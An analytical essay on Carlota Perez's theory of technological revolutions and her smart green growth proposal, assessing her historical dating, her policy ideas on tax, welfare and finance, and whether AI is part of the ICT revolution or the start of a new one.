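# Carlota Perez's smart green growth proposal and the direction of AI

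## Perez's theory and the research project behind the proposal

Carlota Perez is a Venezuelan scholar of technology and economic development. She argues that capitalism advances through technological revolutions, about one every half-century, and that each time governments had to rebuild institutions before the gains reached most people. On this basis she proposes smart green growth, in which governments would steer information technology, including artificial intelligence, towards using less energy and material while creating jobs and better lives, instead of leaving its direction to financial markets. The proposal relies heavily on this history. Good policy might bring about the information revolution's golden age if it is still to come, but the case for acting now needs other support if the revolution is nearly over.

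Perez came to the subject in the mid-1970s, when she joined a Venezuelan research team studying the jump in the oil price from about $2 to $7.50 a barrel. Her task was to look for structural causes. As she told Lebdioui (2025), in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, she found that everything developed since the car used oil or electricity or consisted of petrochemical materials. She concluded that expensive oil would push innovation away from these technologies and toward microelectronics, which were getting cheaper. She took the idea into government before academia, serving from 1980 to 1983 as the founding director of technological development at Venezuela's Ministry of Industry, where she created the country's first venture capital fund.

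In the 1980s Perez began to work with Christopher Freeman, a British economist of innovation whom she later married. Both started from the work of Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who treated innovation as the engine of growth and thought it drove long waves of rising and falling output. They kept his view that innovation drives growth but came to doubt the long waves. Schumpeter's dating put the 1920s in a downswing, but the American economy boomed in that decade, and most of the technologies behind the post-war prosperity took shape then. In *From long waves to great surges* (2015), Perez describes how she set GDP aside and traced the spread of technologies instead. Her view of finance changed during the Nasdaq boom of the late 1990s, when she concluded that speculative money pays for the early experiments in every revolution. She combined this view of finance with her account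 of how technologies spread in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), still her best-known book.

### What counts as a revolution

The 2002 definition of a technological revolution, which Perez repeats in *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), requires a "strongly interrelated constellation of technical innovations" able to upend the whole economy and drive a long upsurge of development. A single invention, however powerful, does not qualify. The cluster generally includes a cheap input that every industry uses, often a source of energy, along with new products and processes and a new infrastructure that usually makes transport and communication faster, more reliable and much cheaper. As firms learn to use the cluster, they come to share a common sense about how to produce and organise, which Perez calls a techno-economic paradigm. In *Technological Revolutions* (Perez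 and Murray Leach, 2022), the mass-production paradigm consists of scale, standard products and hierarchical firms, and the information technology paradigm consists of networks, adaptability and knowledge as capital. Perez uses the term "great surge of development" for the whole process by which a revolution and its paradigm spread.

She counts five revolutions. The dates in the table are those of the 2015 paper, and the last column is plain subtraction.

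| Revolution | Opening event | Turning point | Golden age | Years until the next revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771, Arkwright's mill (Britain) | 1793–97 | "Great British leap" | 58 |
| Steam and railways | 1829, the Rocket locomotive (Britain) | 1848–50 | Victorian boom | 46 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875, Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant (US) | 1890–95 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the US | 33 |
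| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908, Ford's Model T (US) | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | Post-war boom | 63 |
| Information and communications technology (ICT) | 1971, Intel's microprocessor (US) | 2000–03, then 2008 onwards | None so far | 55 and counting |

The interview with Lebdioui gives the Belle Époque as 1871–1914, but 1871 is almost certainly a misprint. In Perez's scheme, the steel revolution began in 1875 and its turning point ended around 1895, so the Belle Époque, its golden age, cannot have started in 1871. The interview's dates for the other two golden ages, 1850–73 and 1950–73, fit her scheme.

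### Mass production as the worked example

Perez divides each surge into two halves with a break between them. The first half is the installation period, which for mass production ran from the Model T to the crash of 1929. Finance led this period, and investors put large sums into cars, housing, radio, aviation and electricity, while the assembly line and mechanised farming destroyed many jobs. In *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?*, a 2017 roundtable published by strategy+business, she said the richest 1 per cent received 25 per cent of income in the 1920s, compared with 10 per cent by the 1950s.

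Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, quotes Perez's explanation from her 2002 book of why such a boom has to end in a crash. She points to two imbalances. Concentrated wealth funds the investment but leaves too few buyers for what the new industries could produce at full scale, and the prices of paper assets diverge from real value.

The crash begins the turning point, a period of recession and political anger in which societies either rebuild their institutions or fail to. The technology does not determine which happens. In the 2002 book, Perez treats Hitler's war economy as a deployment "of a sort", and Soviet planning as another way of using mass production intensively. This is why she ends the European turning point in 1933, even though that year did not begin good times.

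In Perez's account, the second half, the deployment period, followed the war in the Western democracies. Before the car, land between railway stations was cheap because few people could use it. Cars and roads made it possible to build inexpensive mass-produced houses there, each with appliances and a car. The welfare state, stronger unions and minimum wages gave workers the means to buy them, and the Cold War gave innovation a second direction. Companies paid high wages and high taxes, and the money came back to them as demand. By the 1970s markets were saturated and productivity gains had shrunk. Because the industries of one revolution tend to mature together, profits came under pressure across the economy at once, and a search began for something radically new, which led to the microprocessor.

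### The unfinished sequel

The 2002 book is mostly about installation and finance. Perez has since turned to what governments do in the second half of a technological revolution, in a research project first named *Beyond the Technological Revolution* and now called *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*. Its questions include whether fears of mass unemployment are short-sighted, whether widening income inequality is cyclical and therefore reversible, whether the welfare state has a future, and whether green growth could do for ICT what suburbs and the Cold War did for mass production. Another open question in the project is whether the ICT revolution is at its turning point, in deployment, or close to exhaustion, though Perez treats this as settled in her other writing.

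She has already described some findings. She told Lebdioui that in each earlier golden age, the leading states made major changes in three areas. They gave investment a direction and secured the revenue and civil servants to sustain it. They regulated the dominant companies and tied finance back to production. And they used welfare and spending on infrastructure, education and health to reverse the rise in inequality.

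Anthemis Group, a firm that invests in companies trying to change financial services, funds the project. Perez states in her note on Anthemis that the funding is separate from the firm's commercial activity and leaves her team completely independent. She also says the firm operates in line with many premises of her first book. The funder is therefore sympathetic to her work and has business interests in finance, a sector she wants governments to rein in.

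The Anthemis-funded project is only loosely connected to University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (IIPP). Perez is an honorary professor at IIPP and sits on its advisory board. She also led the historical part of BEYOND4.0, an EU-funded study of digital technology and work. Her 2022 paper with Tamsin Murray Leach came out of that study and appeared under IIPP's name. The two projects are easy to confuse because Murray Leach also manages the Anthemis-funded one, but its team page lists no IIPP role for anyone.

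The planned book has not appeared. In December 2026 Perez's *Research Project* page still described it as current work, and the newest item in her list of books was a Chinese edition of the 2002 volume. Her historical case for the state is therefore scattered across papers, talks and interviews, though it is the part of her theory that the policy proposal depends on most.

### Fifty-five years without a golden age

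In a March 2019 tweet, which Stratechery reproduces, Perez compared the present to the 1930s, saying that two financial frenzies had passed and no golden age had arrived. She has held this view since. She says a surge usually lasts 50 to 60 years and concedes that this one is taking much longer.

The table suggests that the present surge is unusual for the length of its turning point rather than for its age. An age of 55 is unremarkable in itself, since only one of the four earlier intervals falls between 50 and 60 years and the mass production surge lasted 63. Earlier turning points, however, took between two and about fourteen years. The present one began with the dot-com crash of 2000 and, on Perez's account, has not finished. Even counting from 2008, it has lasted eighteen years.

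Perez took up the puzzle in June 2022 in an essay for IIPP's blog, *A long delayed golden age*. By her own summary, three of her six reasons lie in the nature of the revolution and three in its context, with China and "decoupled global finance" the main ones. The newsletter Just Two Things, in *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022), sets out all six:

1. This revolution mechanises mental work, where earlier ones mechanised manual work.
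2. It is global, and so more complex.
3. Its infrastructure came late. The microprocessor dates from 1971, but the US government handed the internet to private business only in the 1990s.
4. Global finance has too much power. Perez told Lebdioui that the authorities met both crashes with free money "to continue the casino".
5. Old people dominate politics. In the roundtable she blamed longer lives for a slow handover to younger "digital natives".
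6. China. She had made a related point about offshoring in the roundtable: once firms can produce and sell abroad, low wages at home no longer hurt them, and they lose a motive for supporting anything like the post-war bargain.

These arguments vary in strength. Late infrastructure can explain slow progress in the 1980s, but hardly in the 2020s. Global reach is also a weak explanation, because Perez herself describes the steel surge as globalised, and its turning point took only five years. The arguments about finance and offshoring are stronger because they identify a change in who gains from a settlement between business and society.

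A more general difficulty is that a pattern with movable dates can be made to fit almost any evidence. Bertrand Roehner (2003), reviewing *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, liked the book but warned that five cases are very few, since they cannot pin down a mechanism with more than five adjustable parameters. He also took her scheme to mean that the world of January 2003 was already in "synergy", the first phase of deployment. Thompson likewise reads the book's introduction as placing the turning point at the dot-com crash. Perez later extended the turning point to include the crisis of 2008. Older dates vary too. The first turning point is 1793–97 in the 2015 paper and 1797–1801 in the 2022 one, and mass production begins sometimes with the Model T in 1908 and sometimes with Ford's assembly line in 1913.

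Perez acknowledges all of this. She wrote in 2015 that the dating is "inevitably fuzzy" and that the regularity lies in the type of process. She added that researchers can test long waves statistically, whereas great surges are a historical narrative. Her 2002 book made the golden age depend on institutional and social choices, so the absence of a golden age does not contradict what she wrote, but this condition also means that no delay, however long, could count against her theory.

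In *The Death and Birth of Technological Revolutions* (2021), Thompson argued that deployment had followed the dot-com crash more or less on schedule. He noted that more than four billion people had internet access and that the best returns were coming from established companies such as Apple, Amazon and Google. In the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger's account of the argument, these companies were expanding by reinvesting their own profits, as production capital should in Perez's theory. Thompson also saw signs of maturity, with new products saturating their markets within a few years. He cited Chinese censorship and American mass surveillance as examples of governments and technology firms working together, writing that "synergies are not always golden." He admitted he was not sure his rebuttal was correct.

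Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of deployment. Thompson looks at how far the technology has spread and who is funding it, and his evidence is good by the 2015 paper's own measure, which is diffusion across the economy. Perez and Murray Leach add the political condition that production capital takes over from finance only if political forces can strike a bargain that benefits both business and society. Without that condition, the world could be well into deployment and still have no golden age.

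The historical record gives some reason to drop it. The newsletter Just Two Things points out that wage suppression and unrest marked the deployment of cotton and canals from 1797 to 1829, and that extreme inequality and violent strikes marked that of steel and electricity. Political reform came only at the end of each, with the Reform Act of 1832 and the Liberal welfare laws from 1906. By the newsletter's own estimate, the ICT surge is nearly over. Perez partly agrees about the earlier surges. She said in the roundtable that poverty was rife in the Belle Époque, and she wrote in 2015 that the Victorian boom raised the industrial and professional elites, while the working classes of the rich countries had to wait for mass production. On this reading, only the post-war boom was a golden age in the full sense. Perez and Murray Leach dispute this. They argue that the economist Thomas Piketty's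 inequality data make the post-war decades look exceptional because the series covers only one full revolution and starts and stops mid-surge.

The same paper contains her broadest answer to disputes about dating the revolutions. It compares her five revolutions with the three of the historian David Landes, the four of Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum, and the two "machine ages" of Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Perez and Murray Leach hold that all of these are theoretical frameworks, each suited to a particular question, and that nobody can judge them simply correct or incorrect. They had hoped to compare the historical data behind the schemes, but found it too scant and contested.

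This seems fair as a remark about how many revolutions to count, but it is harder to reconcile with how she uses her own count. When she tells a government that it is in a period like the 1930s, she implies that bold action can release a boom. If she had compared the present to the 1970s, when the revolution was exhausted, her advice would be different, so the government needs to know which comparison is better. Her causal claims are easier to check than her dates, especially the claim that governments changed course before prosperity spread. The timing of the reforms of 1832 and 1906 counts against that claim.

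## What smart green growth would have governments do

Since at least 2013, when she published *Unleashing a golden age after the financial collapse*, Perez has wanted governments to make the environmentally better choice the most profitable one, a strategy she calls tilting the playing field. Governments would use taxes, rules, subsidies and public purchasing, and would leave most of the innovation to companies.

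### Why green technology needs a push

Perez treats green as a direction for the information revolution rather than a revolution in its own right. A revolution, as she defines it, requires closely interrelated technologies, and green technologies share too little knowledge to qualify. She told Lebdioui that being an expert in solar power does not make someone an expert in wind. In *The green transformation as a new direction for techno-economic development*, Lema and Perez (2024) argue that progress in wind turbines does nothing for heat pumps or efficient buildings, while any advance in mobile phones is sure to benefit computers.

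Investors fund a technological revolution without being prompted because each advance makes others more profitable, but somebody has to make green technologies profitable first. Perez gives the example of solar power. Germany guaranteed a worthwhile price for solar electricity, China subsidised production, and large-scale manufacturing brought the cost down. Lema and Perez add that high oil prices had earlier set off a burst of green investment, but without such support it practically stopped when oil became cheap again in the 1990s, and many of the companies went bankrupt.

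John Mathews, a management professor at Macquarie University, applied Perez's own criteria and reached the opposite conclusion. In *The renewable energies technology surge* (2012), he argued that renewable energy was becoming a sixth paradigm, growing inside the fifth as firms applied information technology to the electricity grid. He argued that renewable energy was getting cheaper, was almost unlimited in supply and had uses everywhere. Renewables made up 102 of the 208 gigawatts of generating capacity added worldwide in 2011. Mathews expected them to cost the same as conventional power by about 2015 and forecast a speculative bubble that could burst between 2015 and 2020. He later put green hydrogen at the centre of the new paradigm. Lema and Perez reply that hydrogen could change energy, steel and cement without having the economy-wide effects of a technological revolution.

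Mathews was right that solar and wind power would become cheap, though no crash on the scale of 1929 or 2000 followed. His case on synergy is also stronger than Perez allows, because technologies can benefit one another through markets without sharing any engineering. Cheap batteries make solar panels more valuable, and Lema and Perez themselves describe smart grids that join many energy sources into one system. Perez's argument is stronger outside electricity. Cheap solar panels do not make it cheaper to insulate an old house or repair a washing machine, and she expects many of the new jobs to come from such work.

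### The suburban precedent

Perez uses the post-war suburb as her model of a direction guided by policy. Lema and Perez compare the policies behind the suburbs with those governments have begun to use for greening. The table gives a shortened version of their comparison.

| | Suburbanisation (mainly rich countries) | Greening (worldwide) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Unemployment insurance, stronger unions, minimum wages, pensions, tax relief for mortgages but not rent | Guaranteed prices for green power, public purchasing, end dates for fossil fuels, subsidies for solar panels, electric cars and insulation |
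| Supply | State backing for mortgages, favourable planning laws, public housebuilding | Carbon taxes, support for green research, tax breaks, compulsory recycling |
| Public goods | Roads, water, sewers, electricity, telephones | Demonstration projects, recycling plants, charging points |
| Finance | Savings and loan banks, fixed interest rates, smaller down payments, help for veterans | Green bonds, sustainability ratings, investor alliances, subsidies |
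| International | Not relevant | UN climate convention, Kyoto Protocol, Paris Agreement, Sustainable Development Goals |

The best evidence for the precedent concerns jobs and comes from an expert group that Perez chaired for the European Commission. In *Changing gear in R&I*, Perez, Vellinga and colleagues (2016) point out that American manufacturing output almost tripled between 1947 and 1970, while manufacturing employment rose by only 30 per cent. Over the same years, employment in government, trade and services more than doubled. The suburban way of life created most of the new work, in shops, schools, insurance and entertainment. On this evidence, a forecast that counts only the jobs robots will destroy leaves out the jobs that new ways of living may create.

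The suburban policies in the table, however, gave households money and security. A factory worker could take on a mortgage because wages rose with productivity, insurance covered a lay-off and the interest rate was fixed. The greening policies mostly subsidise products and label investments, and none raises wages or protects incomes. Perez proposes such measures elsewhere, but governments have not included them in their green programmes.

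Suburbanisation also had help that greening will not have. Lema and Perez acknowledge that it depended on cheap energy and raw materials from what was then called the Third World, and Perez told Lebdioui that the suburbs led to the present climate crisis. This weakens the parallel more than she and Lema allow. Suburban life was affordable partly because nobody paid for the carbon, whereas greening requires energy and materials to become more expensive. The Cold War also brought research money and political pressure, as fear of communism led governments to accept strong unions. Climate change could create similar pressure, but so far it has been much weaker. The suburbs are therefore good evidence both that a government can set a direction for a whole economy and that the direction can do great harm decades later.

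### Taxes, welfare and finance

Tax is Perez's main instrument. In *Digital and green* (2020), a post for her research project *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, she suggests replacing value added tax with a tax on the materials, energy and transport that go into a product. A repair or a music lesson would then be taxed much less than a heavy appliance shipped across the world. If the tax worked, people would use less material and the revenue would shrink, so governments would have to keep raising the rate or find other income. The tax would also fall hardest on poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income on energy. Perez acknowledges that such measures can provoke anger, citing the *gilets jaunes* protests in France and the reaction in London to charges on polluting vehicles.

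Perez's welfare proposals could help people cope with higher energy prices. In *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (2018), a critique of Brynjolfsson and McAfee, she proposes that the state automatically pay everyone a basic income, which people who earned enough would return through their taxes. She argues that a steady payment suits people with irregular work. She prefers it to a negative income tax, in which the state tops up low earnings, because employers might cut wages in response. She also suggests that banks could take in people's irregular earnings and pay them out as a regular monthly sum. She doesn't say in either post how large the basic income would be, so it is impossible to tell whether it would offset higher energy prices or what it would cost.

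The 2018 post is much more exact about finance. Perez would tax capital gains made within a day at 90 per cent and lower the rate in steps, to 10 per cent after five years and 2 per cent after ten. This would discourage quick trading and encourage investment in companies that make things. The expert group had also worried about short-term trading. It cited Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, who estimated that the average time investors held a share had fallen from about six years in 1950 to less than six months.

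Perez uses American figures to answer the fear that high taxes would discourage investment. Investment averaged 16 per cent of GDP in the period up to 1970, during which the top rate of income tax reached as much as 93 per cent, and 17 per cent after the tax cuts that followed. This shows that high tax rates and healthy investment can coexist, but it is weaker evidence for her capital gains schedule, which is a different tax. The schedule would also reward any long-term investment, whether or not it was green. An investor who held a stake in an oil field for ten years would also pay 2 per cent, so other policies would have to steer investment towards green projects.

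### Purchasing, internet access and the Global South

The expert group uses Stockholm as an example of public purchasing. From 1994 the city replaced its own vehicles with cleaner ones and worked with fuel companies to install biogas and ethanol pumps, so that the cars and their fuel would become available together. Purchase subsidies and free parking came next, followed by an exemption from the congestion charge. By 2010 clean vehicles made up about 40 per cent of new car sales. The city's purchases helped open the market, but statistical analysis found that the exemption mattered most.

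Lema and Perez also want full, low-cost internet access across every country, so that rural people can find work and services without moving to city slums. One of their examples is M-KOPA, a Kenyan company that sells solar kits to homes without mains electricity. Customers pay in small instalments by mobile phone, and a chip in each kit connects it to the company's payment system. M-KOPA has reached more than a million households in Kenya and other African countries. These sales depended on credit as well as digital technology, and internet access alone does not provide credit.

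Perez also wants development in the Global South to create the kind of demand that well-paid workers supplied after the Second World War, because China and the West are competing for the same customers. More consumer goods production would move south, and the industrialising countries would buy green equipment, infrastructure and technical services from the north. Lema and Perez would pay for much of the greening with a tax on global financial transactions. They would also drop the World Trade Organization's strictest limits on tariffs, subsidies and public purchasing, which many governments already ignore.

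This is the most ambitious part of the plan and probably the hardest to carry out. Lema and Perez concede that mineral wealth has not so far led countries into green industry, and that Chile, despite its mines, has not built a competitive group of mining suppliers. Voters in rich countries would also see more factories leave, and Perez herself blames lost jobs and skills for the rise of populism.

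### A different good life

Perez (2014), in *A new age of technological progress*, writes that the green life must be "creative, healthy, pleasurable and comfortable". She does not expect guilt or fear to change how people live. She wants people to spend more on intangible consumption (services, care, learning, culture and digital goods) and less on objects they soon throw away. Her colleague Murray Leach, in *Why governments should be helping us to live the green good life*, argues that earlier revolutions also created work through new ways of living. Victorian city-dwellers needed streets, lighting and sewers, and the professional classes of the Belle Époque paid for travel, publishing and public entertainment.

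Care and teaching are hard to make more productive. In Perez's proposal, highly automated industries would produce the wealth to pay for them, and a fair tax system would move part of it into care and other services. This has a precedent in the post-war service industries, which the expert group notes were less productive than manufacturing and relied on demand from taxes and high wages. Automation therefore helps her plan only if governments can tax the gains, which depends on reforming finance.

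Most people may not want this life. Perez says the young and the more educated are already adopting it, but they may be unusual. The suburbs gave workers more space and more possessions than their parents had. A family still saving for its first car probably would not be happy to spend its next pay rise on yoga and concerts, though a family that already owns two might be.

The 2016 expert group turned these ideas into advice for the European Union. It named four obstacles: outdated regulation, a poor investment climate, contradictory policies, and no good way for governments to share what they had learned. It recommended aligning all EU policy with a green direction. The Commission had asked how research and innovation could make green growth a driver of recovery, so the group had little reason to question whether growth could be green. One member disagreed with parts of the comparison with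 the 1930s.

The group cites an estimate by Green Alliance, a British think tank, that reuse, repair and recycling could create more than 200,000 jobs in the UK by 2030. Under the same estimate, unemployment would fall by only about 54,000, presumably because most of the new jobs would go to people who would have worked anyway.

### The 80-year refrigerator

Perez's most frequent example is appliance rental. Manufacturers would make very durable machines and rent the newest models to the rich, then to a second and a third user at lower prices. A chip would record each machine's history, and repairers would print spare parts from online files. She imagines a refrigerator that works well for 80 years. She told Lebdioui that limits on materials would otherwise make it impossible to put one in every home on the planet.

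Perez gives no prices, so the figures below are illustrative. They compare two ways of keeping food cold for 30 years. One household buys a €500 fridge and replaces it after 10 and 20 years. Another buys a single €1,100 fridge and spends €15 a year on maintenance. The last row discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year, because money can earn interest until it is spent.

| | Three cheap fridges | One durable fridge |
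|---|---|---|
| No materials charge | €1,500 | €1,550 |
| €60 materials charge on each fridge | €1,680 | €1,610 |
| Same charge, discounted at 5% | about €1,115 | about €1,391 |

Ignoring interest, a €60 charge makes the durable fridge cheaper, as Perez would hope, but the cheap fridges cost less once the interest rate exceeds roughly 0.75 per cent. At 5 per cent, the charge would have to rise to about €340 per fridge for the durable one to be cheaper. With the €60 charge, even a durable fridge that lasted 80 years would cost slightly more at that rate than eight cheap ones, about €1,454 against €1,421 in present value.

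Rental would help a household that cannot pay €1,160 upfront, but the rental company would still have to borrow the money and recover the interest. Cheap long-term credit, which helped the suburbs grow, may therefore matter more to this plan than a materials tax. The sums leave out electricity, and an old fridge might use more of it unless the owner kept upgrading the parts. Low rents could also make it harder to support the hundreds of thousands of jobs that Perez expects, because €15 a year does not buy much of a repairer's time.

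### From isolated patches to a lasting direction

Perez told Lebdioui that the EU Green Deal and the US Inflation Reduction Act were "isolated patches" on an old framework. Both have since narrowed or shrunk. In February 2025 the Commission presented the Clean Industrial Deal, now its main sustainability strategy. Urban and Tekin (2026), in *From green to clean to eco-social*, a policy brief for the Brussels think tank CEPS, compare it with the Green Deal, parts of which governments are still carrying out. The earlier plan covered ecosystems, natural resources and health, while the new one concentrates on cutting industrial emissions and making European industry more competitive. The word "wellbeing" does not appear in the new plan's text. The plan keeps the promises of training and good jobs, mainly because industry needs skilled workers, and offers guidance on the social leasing of clean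 products, which is close to Perez's rental idea.

The American law fared worse. In July 2025 Congress set its tax credits for electric car buyers to expire at the end of September, and those for home insulation and heat pumps at the end of the year. To claim their credits, wind and solar developers had to begin construction by 4 July 2026 or have their projects running by the end of 2027. Support for nuclear power and grid batteries was to last longer.

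These reversals fit Perez's view that piecemeal policy is weak, but they also raise a problem for her alternative, because reforming tax, welfare, finance and trade together would have many more opponents than a set of tax credits that could not survive a change of government. Some of the expert group's own examples were short-lived. It praised Britain's plan to make all new homes zero-carbon by 2016, which the government had already dropped in 2015, and the UK Green Investment Bank, which the government sold in 2017.

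Perez replies that capitalism changes only in a major crisis. She points to the pandemic, when businesses that had preached free markets turned to the state for help, and thinks political chaos, global debt or climate disasters could force a larger change. In *Why everybody –including business– should support the Green New Deal* (2019), she recalls that Roosevelt's critics called him both a fascist and a communist for proposing measures that later supported the post-war boom. Radical policies can become normal, but a crisis is not enough to make that happen, since those of 2008 and 2020 both brought enormous state intervention without producing the settlement she wants.

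Another objection is that governments choose directions badly, or let established industries choose for them. Climate policy is an example by Perez's own account. She thinks governments began with electric cars, which need huge amounts of material, when they could have begun with insulation, appliance rental and cheap local food, all of which would have helped poorer people. The expert group also praised a process in which EU policymakers and car industry leaders agreed on a long-term direction, a year after Volkswagen admitted to cheating on diesel emissions tests. The scandal shows why close cooperation with an industry is risky, though not that this process was at fault.

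Perez and colleagues argue that policy should favour a broad green trend across all industries and leave companies free to decide what to make. This would reduce the risk of betting on one bad technology. But officials would still have to decide what counts as green, and the group's definition includes healthy eating and exercise, so lobbyists could dispute much of what qualifies. A tax on materials and energy is less exposed to this problem than subsidies, because companies pay for what they use and officials don't have to judge whether their products are green.

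## Whether AI fits the pattern, and who should direct it

Most of Perez's proposals concern digital technology as a whole. Her fullest account of AI is the March 2024 essay *What Is AI's Place in History?*, in which she argues that AI, though revolutionary, is a new part of the ICT revolution that began half a century earlier. She groups them together because AI depends on the internet, the internet depends on powerful microprocessors, and all three help to mechanise mental work.

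She supports this with older technologies that looked revolutionary at the time. In the 1930s nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber began to spread into every industry. They changed production methods, displaced many skills and wrecked the economies of several countries that exported natural materials, yet Perez treats them as part of mass production. Electricity let factories power each machine separately and helped cities expand along tramlines and build skyscrapers. She places it inside the age of steel because electrical equipment and long-distance cables needed cheap steel.

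The classification matters because Perez wants investors to lead the first decades of a revolution and governments to direct the later ones. That would favor leaving AI largely to the markets if it is the start of a sixth revolution, but directing it publicly now if it is a late part of the fifth. The classification matters less for welfare policy. Perez told Lebdioui that when a new revolution replaces an exhausted one, the state must both make room for experiments and protect people who lose their jobs and skills.

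In 2024 Carlota Perez wrote that AI might become a third leap for ICT, after the microprocessor and the internet. According to the research project page on her website, the third wave has already begun. This change makes AI more important in her scheme but weakens her case for state direction. She told Lebdioui that the state should return because the market has tested the potential of the new technologies. That is a fair description of smartphones or online shopping, but companies are still finding out what AI can do. If a third wave has only just begun, part of the ICT revolution is back in the experimental stage.

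### Plastics, steel and early computers

Perez gave Lebdioui three tests that can help decide which revolution AI belongs to: higher productivity across the economy, shared knowledge and skills, and a new infrastructure. These are more useful than asking whether AI depends on older technology, because new revolutions can depend on it too. Cars needed steel and microprocessors need electricity, but Perez counts mass production and ICT as revolutions in their own right.

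AI may well pass the first test. The second favours Perez, since AI engineers build on existing skills in computing and software. The evidence on infrastructure is mixed. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay available in Chinese as Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), the investor Ruchir Sharma points out that steam and electricity had to wait decades for railways and power grids, whereas commercial AI appeared on screens around the world almost overnight. This was possible because the internet already existed, as Perez's account implies. But AI is also bringing enormous infrastructure of its own. In *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) quotes an estimate by the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh that investment in American data centres and related AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032.

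Perez's own examples also weaken the comparison between AI and plastics. She says a new technology can either blend into the current revolution or become a forerunner of the next. Of the four technologies before AI in the table, only plastics simply blended in. The table shows how many years passed between the start of each revolution and the decade in which she places the technology.

| Technology | Revolution under way | Years since it began | What the technology became |
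|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1890s | Steel | 15–24 | Forerunner |
| Plastics, 1930s | Mass production | 22–31 | Part of the same revolution |
| Bessemer steel, 1860s | Steam and railways | 31–40 | Forerunner |
| Early computers, 1950s and 1960s | Mass production | 42–61 | Forerunner |
| AI, 2020s | ICT | 49–55 so far | Unknown |

The two technologies that arrived latest in a revolution, Bessemer steel and computers, both became central to the next one. AI arrived about as far into the current revolution as early computers did into theirs. But four cases are weak evidence, and Perez could answer that the current surge is moving slowly and AI has arrived in the middle of it. That answer relies on dating that her critics dispute. Her view also leaves room for AI to belong to the next revolution, since she thinks it could prepare the way for a sixth one in biotechnology, nanotechnology or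 new materials.

AI's achievements in 2026 further weaken the comparison with plastics. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for decades. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Better plastics did not help chemists invent new ones, whereas computers did help engineers design better computers. This kind of feedback is therefore already typical of ICT, but until recently people supplied nearly all the ideas. Rita McGrath, a management scholar whose version of the analogy appears on the press page of Carlota Perez's website, says plastic made the petrochemical revolution "ubiquitous in people's lives". The analogy is a good guide to how AI may spread through products and workplaces, but it is a poor guide to what happens if AI also speeds up invention.

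### The case for a break with history

In *The Second Machine Age*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT divide industrial history at the point where machines began to replace brain power as well as muscle. They explain the speed of the change with the story of a chessboard on which each square holds twice as many grains of rice as the one before. The 33rd square holds about 4.3 billion grains, slightly more than the first 32 together, so anyone who judged by the first half of the board would badly underestimate the second.

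Perez replied in a series of posts for her research project. In *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution? (Part 3)* (2017), she accepts that replacing brain power is a real break and that ICT may be the first of a second set of revolutions. But she thinks Brynjolfsson and McAfee have mistaken a turning point for a beginning. The Great Exhibition of 1851 also seemed to open a new world, but railways and better steam engines had been preparing the way for two decades. She argues that the sequence repeats because people keep behaving in similar ways. Managers who succeeded with the old methods cling to them, while financiers can easily move their money to the new ones.

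She also objects that if a new machine age is only now beginning, the only comparable period is the early industrial revolution in England, which leaves governments little to learn from. In the opening post, *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution? (Part 1)* (2016), she calls the pair's proposals timid compared with what Roosevelt and Keynes did about unemployment. She may be right about the proposals, but her account of history is not more accurate because it offers more lessons. Her argument from human behaviour is better, and it is also the one AI could undermine.

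Anton Korinek and other economists have modelled economies in which AI can do most work, including research. In earlier revolutions, workers who lost their jobs could move to tasks that machines did badly. If AI can do almost any mental task, and robots later do most physical ones, few such tasks may remain. The post-war bargain that Perez takes as her model depended on high wages, so it would then break down.

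Automated research might also shorten the half-century cycle of Perez's technological revolutions, but how much depends on what people still have to do. Suppose AI did nine tenths of the work in a research project instantly and people did the rest at the old pace. The project would finish ten times as fast, and better AI could speed it up further only by taking over some of the remaining tenth. Better software cannot simply remove the delays in clinical trials, construction and courts. These delays are probably the best reason to expect some of the old pattern to survive. Similarly, according to a feature in the IMF's magazine (2025), AI may rival steam and electricity, but its full economic effect will take time.

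Perez expects the new jobs to come from services, so her disagreement with these economists depends largely on whether care, teaching and similar work will still need people. If AI does this work badly, or people prefer to deal with a person, she could be right even if machines run most factories and offices. Otherwise governments would have to provide people with an income other than wages, and the basic income she proposes would matter much more than it does in her proposal.

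Tooze (2026) distrusts the search for precedents altogether. In *Against historic normalization*, he argues that people who are uncertain about the present turn to history and arrive at a story with a reassuring end. He mainly criticizes the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project and does not mention Perez, but the criticism partly applies to her. She reminded Lebdioui that the 1930s led to a devastating war and then to a golden age, which offers little comfort to people who have to live through the war. But she has always said that the good ending may not come. Tooze's doubts are closer to her programme in *What times are these?*, where he questions whether an answer to the present crisis can begin with the hope that the EU will regulate financial markets and digital technology.

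### The AI boom

Investors, at least, have behaved much as Perez would expect. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she said in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). She has long told Wladawsky-Berger that the deployment period has not arrived because the crashes of the 2000s did not correct finance enough. She does not expect the next crash to bring a clean start either. Global debt is more than three times GDP, and she warned of "gigantic instability".

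A correction may have begun in October and November 2026, when the PHLX index of chip stocks lost about a quarter of its value. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, which found some 200 booms that needed a physical build-out. Three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. The fall in chip stocks was less than half as deep, but it took only two months.

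These figures make a crash more plausible, but they do not show that AI belongs to the ICT revolution. The busts include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s, neither of which Perez counts as a revolution. If build-outs usually end in busts, a crash in AI shares would be just as likely at the start of a sixth revolution as in the middle of the fifth. A crash would not be a sign of a coming golden age either, since the crashes of 2000 and 2008 did not produce one.

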